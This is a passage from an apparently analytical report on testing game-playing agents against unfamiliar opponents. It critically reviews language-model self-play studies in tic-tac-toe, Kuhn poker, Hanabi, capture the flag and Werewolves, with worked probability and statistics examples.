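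A stand-in that is made to differ from the learners may behave in ways that no real co-player would, like the saboteurs in Overcooked. Practice with it could then be wasted, but the good scores suggest that this was not a serious problem in these five games.

### How different is a held-out opponent?

Keeping an opponent out of training doesn't guarantee that it is unfamiliar, because its policy may be very close to a training opponent's. Suppose the two policies are within ε of each other in every situation, measured by the distance that McKee and colleagues used, and the opponent acts T times in a game. The two opponents then lead to different games with probability at most Tε. If ε is 0.001 and T is 50, at least 95% of games can be the same, so even a badly overfitted agent can lose at most 5% of the range of possible scores.

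Researchers often create scripted opponents by varying a few settings. Four settings with three values each produce 81 opponents. This large number makes the test look broader than it is, because if researchers hold out one opponent, training still includes eight that differ from it in a single setting.

Two of Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma scenarios differ in whether the background agents tolerate a first defection. In both, these agents cooperate until others defect and then defect against everyone. A visitor that never defects provokes neither kind, so the difference may not affect it. For visitors that do defect, the stricter kind is a harder opponent. Plain A3C scores 52.3 with the tolerant kind and 32.9 with the strict one. But the six trained agents finish in the same order with both, apart from a tie, so the second scenario adds little to the comparison.

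A single setting can still affect scores a great deal if it changes the best response. In the colour-matching game, the background agents in three scenarios differ only in which colour they collect. A3C averages 4.4 with its training partners, but 2.7, 1.1 and 1.6 as a visitor to the three groups. Reference agents score between 3.2 and 3.7 in those groups.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has learned to always play paper against the rock-heavy population from the first section. Paper is still the best response to a held-out player who chooses rock 55% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 15%, and it earns the agent 0.4 a game on average. The agent passes the test without having learned to adapt, although it would lose to a player who mostly chooses scissors.

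Before relying on a held-out opponent, researchers can train a best response to the training opponents and test it against the held-out one. If it does almost as well as an agent trained against the held-out opponent, the test is mild, even if that opponent differs from the training opponents in many settings. Opponents made by another team or with another method are more likely to provide a harder test, though they may still share habits with the training population.

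## Language-model agents: training games against new opponents

Researchers can't be sure that a held-out opponent is new to a language-model agent, because nobody knows completely what the model has already encountered. Before training on games, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, which probably includes rules, strategy guides, game records and the code of game-playing programs. "Unseen" usually means only that the opponent was missing from the later, much shorter training on games.

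### How a language model learns from games

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by self-play. One model plays both sides, and training repeats four steps:

1. The game program describes the current position in text.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a move.
3. The game continues to the end, and each side receives its score.
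4. The training algorithm makes the text from turns with above-average results more likely and the text from other turns less likely.

A turn is therefore a whole passage of text. The model writes it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of writing passage a in position s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(a|s) = Π_t π(o_t | s, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

To decide which turns were above average, the algorithm adds up the rewards from turn k to the end of the game, R_k, and subtracts the average for players in the same role:

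A_k = R_k − mean(R)

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.6 and the second averages −0.6. A draw scores 0, which is average across both roles but 0.6 above average for the second player, so training reinforces the second player's moves in that game.

An agent also earns a small bonus for a valid move and loses points for long answers. If it makes an invalid move, the game ends and it loses 10 points. Training ran for only 200 updates, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Some agents trained on just one game, either tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) or a small version of Hanabi, while a generalist agent trained on all three.

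### What pretraining may already have taught

Textbooks and websites explain perfect play in tic-tac-toe and equilibrium play in small poker games. A model that does well against a new opponent in these games may be using strategies from its pretraining text rather than what it learned from its practice opponents. Comparing it with the same model before practice shows how much its play improved, but practice may only have made it use those strategies more reliably.

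Opponents can share this background. Language models learn from much of the same text, and two agents may even start from the same base model, the pretrained network that game training builds on. They may then open a game or interpret a message in the same way without ever having played each other, like the simulated drivers that all started from one imitation policy.

### Tree search and equilibrium poker

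In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Yuan and colleagues tested their agents against programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before each move. In Kuhn poker the opponent played an exact equilibrium policy, and in Leduc poker it played a close approximation of one. Scores run from 0, the worst performance in the study, to 100, the theoretical best. The table shows the scores of a generalist agent that they trained from the larger Qwen3-8B.

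| Game | Practised in training? | Test opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | Tree search | 48.4 | 54.1 |
| Kuhn poker | Yes | Equilibrium | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| Connect Four | No | Tree search | 10.5 | 21.6 |
| Leduc poker | No | Near-equilibrium | 7.3 | 53.9 |

Scores rose against all of these opponents, none of which took part in the training. However, much of the gain may have little to do with opponents. Among the 4-billion-parameter agents, the one trained only on Hanabi scored 40.9 in Kuhn poker, and the generalist, which had practised Kuhn poker, scored 40.1. Both may have learned mainly to finish their reasoning and give a valid move. Practice on the game itself made more difference in tic-tac-toe, where the specialist scored 53.7 and the Hanabi agent 39.6.

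An equilibrium opponent is also less demanding than it sounds, because it doesn't punish every weakness. In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the second bets another chip. In equilibrium, the second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, so the chance that the bettor holds the jack is

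p = (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

Calling the bet wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 4p − 2 = −1. Folding also loses 1. A player who always folds the queen therefore does as well against the equilibrium policy as one who never folds it, but an opponent who bluffed every time would exploit the player who always folds. A high score against an equilibrium player shows that an agent avoids clear mistakes, but the agent may still be easy to exploit.

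In Hanabi, the larger generalist's self-play score rose from 27.0 to 55.3 in the small version and from 4.6 to 37.3 in a harder version it had not trained on. For earlier Hanabi agents, self-play scores were a poor guide to play with new partners.

### Self-play or one fixed opponent

Yuan and colleagues also trained specialists against a single fixed program, a tree-search player in tic-tac-toe or the equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker. Each score below is the average of the results from moving first and moving second.

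| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 53.7 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 43.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe, against tree search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 13.0 | 41.5 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 47.7 | 50.8 | 20.2 | 63.0 |
| Kuhn poker, against the equilibrium policy | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that training against a fixed opponent leads to overfitting. But the table mostly compares performance in different games, not against different opponents in the same game. In tic-tac-toe, the agent trained against tree search scored 11 points higher than the self-play agent, which is unsurprising because it had practised against one of the test opponents. It also did better in Kuhn poker but worse in Connect Four.

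The zeros may mean that the agent stopped producing valid moves, not just that it played poorly. The agent trained against the equilibrium policy got the minimum score in every game except the one it trained on, including both versions of Hanabi. The table gives only one score for each kind of training, with no spread across runs.

### The mix of opponents in tic-tac-toe

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept the game the same and varied the training opponents. They started from Qwen3-4B too, but trained it to adapt over a series of games. The agent plays the same opponent three times, and after each game it writes a note on what went wrong, which becomes part of its prompt for the next. If R_n is the result of game n, the agent's reward for that game is its improvement, R_n − R_{n−1}, with R_0 = 0. Over three games the rewards add up to

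R_1 + (R_2 − R_1) + (R_3 − R_2) = R_3

Apart from discounting, only the last game counts, so the agent can use the first two to work out which opponent it is facing, even if it loses them.

The training opponents were tree-search players, players with a preferred pattern of moves, and players that moved at random. When the agent trained half the time against search players and half against the other two kinds, it won 67.2% of its final games against a player that ran 100 simulations. When the researchers shifted the mix towards patterned players, its win rate fell to 57.8%.

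Yang and colleagues see this as evidence for training against diverse opponents, but the skewed mix also gave the agent less practice against search players, the kind of opponent used in the test. An agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better than the one trained on the balanced mix. If that single opponent was the search player, as seems likely, the scores simply rise with the amount of practice against search players.

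The gap could also be due to chance. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of games out of 128. If the test had 128 games, the 9.4-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors.

Against a stronger search player, with 1,000 simulations, the order reversed, and the agent trained on several opponents reached a 100% success rate in fewer games than the one trained on a single opponent. Winning against this player is almost impossible, so success here means a draw, and the 100% is not comparable with the 67.2%. The reversal suggests that the single-opponent agent had learned to exploit errors that the stronger player doesn't make. But perfect play draws with any strong opponent, so an agent can succeed here without adapting to its opponent. Both test opponents also use the same kind of search, in different amounts.

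The Kuhn poker results are even less conclusive. The trained agent won 65.6% of hands, and the untrained model won 64.8% when given a simple prompt to reason before acting, a difference of one hand in 128.

### Beliefs learned from copies

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a language model to guess its opponent's private information on each turn and then choose a move based on that guess. The model again plays both sides, in Kuhn poker and in a bargaining game where holding out for a better deal can make negotiations break down. Training alternates between guessing and choosing moves. Because the private information often stays hidden, a guess earns a reward if it predicts well what the agent observes next.

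If z is the hidden information and o_1, …, o_t are the observations so far, the ideal belief gives each possible z a probability proportional to

P(z) Π_k P(o_k | z, play before step k)

Many of the observations are the opponent's actions, so the probabilities in the product depend on the opponent's policy. In the poker example, suppose the second player bluffs with probability b when holding the jack. After a bet, the chance that this player holds the jack is b/(1 + b), which is 1/4 for the equilibrium player, 1/2 for one who always bluffs and 0 for one who never does. An agent that has only played copies of itself will tend to assume that its opponent bluffs as often as it does. If it folds the queen against a constant bluffer, it loses 1 chip when calling would have broken even on average. If it calls a player who never bluffs, it loses 2 chips instead of 1.

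In both games, *EpiAgent* reports that its agent did better than prompted models and a model trained by reinforcement learning without the guessing step. The agent's guesses about copies of itself also became more accurate during training, but this accuracy may not carry over to opponents trained differently. The problem could be worse when the agent moves later, because it has seen more of the opponent's behaviour and so has more to misread. Averaging results over both positions could hide this difference.

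### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also write a program that plays a game, rather than playing it itself. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated game of capture the flag at sea, with three players on each team. The language model receives a Python program and its results against several opponents, and returns a revised program. The search keeps the promising programs and continues for 400 rounds.

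FAMOU adds each new best program to the set of opponents, much as policy-space response oracles add new policies. It also doubles the weight of the opponent the best program does worst against, and it rechecks promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of 3. Two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, have none of these three features.

Li and colleagues ran each method three times with each of two language models. The final programs then played 20 games against each of ten opponents, half of them held out. The table gives average win rates. (The figures for familiar opponents follow from the published overall and held-out rates.)

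| Method | Language model | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

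Every method did worse against held-out opponents. With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve and FAMOU did about equally well against familiar opponents, but ShinkaEvolve was 27.5 points behind FAMOU against held-out ones, so harder opponents can't explain most of its drop. This gap is about five times its standard error across the three runs. With Gemini, FAMOU's lead of 19.5 points is only about twice its standard error.

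It is less clear which part of FAMOU helped. Removing the longer rechecks lowered the overall score most, from 0.521 to 0.385, while removing the new opponents lowered it to 0.450. The score combines win rate and winning margin over all ten opponents. Results over three games were almost unrelated to results over 20 to 40, so FAMOU may have gained as much from measuring programs accurately as from facing new opponents. Each of these variants ran only once, and the full method's score varied by about 0.11 between runs. FAMOU also played more games than competing methods in the same number of rounds.

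The held-out programs are all hand-written rules, like four of the five familiar ones, and some use similar ideas, such as auctions to assign roles. In a 2026 competition against opponents from outside the study, a program evolved with FAMOU came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation. This supports transfer to other teams' programs, but the evidence comes from a single entry.

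Pretraining also contributes here. Li and colleagues note that the evolved programs contain tactics that the starting programs lacked, including a short look-ahead for each possible heading. That tactic adapts a robotics method from 1997, which may well have been in the language model's training data.

### Werewolves that won 89% or 37%

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models in 22 games without training them on any of the games. In one game, Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day all the surviving players talk and vote on whom to remove. The villagers win by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many werewolves as villagers.

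GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of 27 tournament games against villages run by the other nine models, but only 37% of 60 self-play games against villages run by GPT-5-mini. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Unlike most of the agents in this report, GPT-5-mini's werewolves did much better against unfamiliar opponents.

The strength of the villages can explain why GPT-5-mini's werewolves do better against other models than against copies of GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their votes for a werewolf, while the four smallest models' villagers cast between 16% and 37%, no better than voting at random. If GPT-5-mini's werewolves won all 21 games against seven weaker villages and half of the six games against two stronger ones, they would win 24 of 27, or 89%. They would need no special skill against unfamiliar models to do this, and no weakness against copies except that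 the copies are good villagers.

On the Elo scale, the change from 37% to 89% corresponds to villages that are weaker by

400 log₁₀[(0.89/0.11) / (0.37/0.63)] ≈ 456 points

This is well within the 725 points that separate the best and worst models in the game.

If a model wins most of its games on both sides against other models, its combined win rate must also fall in self-play, where the two rates have to add up to 100%. Against the other models, GPT-5-mini won 96% of its games as the villagers and 89% on the other side. In self-play, these rates fell to 63% and 37%, a combined loss of 85 percentage points. Any model with the same two tournament results would lose the same total.

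GPT-5-mini's villagers might also find its werewolves easier to detect because the two groups talk and reason alike. To test this, researchers could compare how GPT-5-mini's villagers and equally strong villagers from another model do against those werewolves. GPT-4o's villagers are a good candidate, since they vote for a werewolf 76% of the time, but they face GPT-5-mini's werewolves in only three games of the tournament. Across all the competitive games, He and colleagues found that a model's results depended little on which opponents it faced once their ratings were taken into account. This makes a large effect of familiarity less likely, though still possible in a single game.

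The settings also weakened the pool, because GPT-5-mini used its default reasoning and the Qwen3 models ran without their step-by-step thinking mode. One model controls every member of a team, so the tournament does not test how well a villager works with unfamiliar partners.

### Separating training from prompts and base models

A prompt can change a result as much as game training can. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini reviewed ten of its own games of Werewolves and wrote a strategy guide, which was then added to the werewolves' prompts. The werewolves won 67% of games against unmodified copies, up from 37%. Another guide, which the model wrote from the rules without playing, cut their win rate to 18%. It recommended calling test votes to see who defends whom, and the villagers usually voted against whoever called them. The model was the same in every case, so comparing two agents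 with different prompts can't isolate the effect of their training.

The studies also differ in how much their opponents have in common with the agent.

| Study | Repeated training runs | Unfamiliar opponents | Link to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | No spread reported | Search programs and equilibrium policies | No shared base model, except in Hanabi, where the partner is a copy |
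| Yang and colleagues | No spread reported | Search programs and a near-equilibrium policy | The search players resemble one kind of training opponent |
| Li and colleagues | Three per method, one per variant | Mostly hand-written programs | Similar tactics in some programs |
| He and colleagues | No game training | Nine other language models | Overlapping training text, same prompt template |

The search programs and poker policies share no pretraining with the agent, but playing against them doesn't test whether two language models from different developers could coordinate. To test that, researchers could adapt the laser tag matrix by training two agents by self-play from each of two base models, giving all four the same prompt, and pairing them in a cooperative game such as Hanabi. If agents scored lower with the other agent from the same base model than with copies of themselves, that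 would point to habits from game training. A further drop with agents from the other base model would point to differences left by pretraining, provided the agents were about equally skilled.
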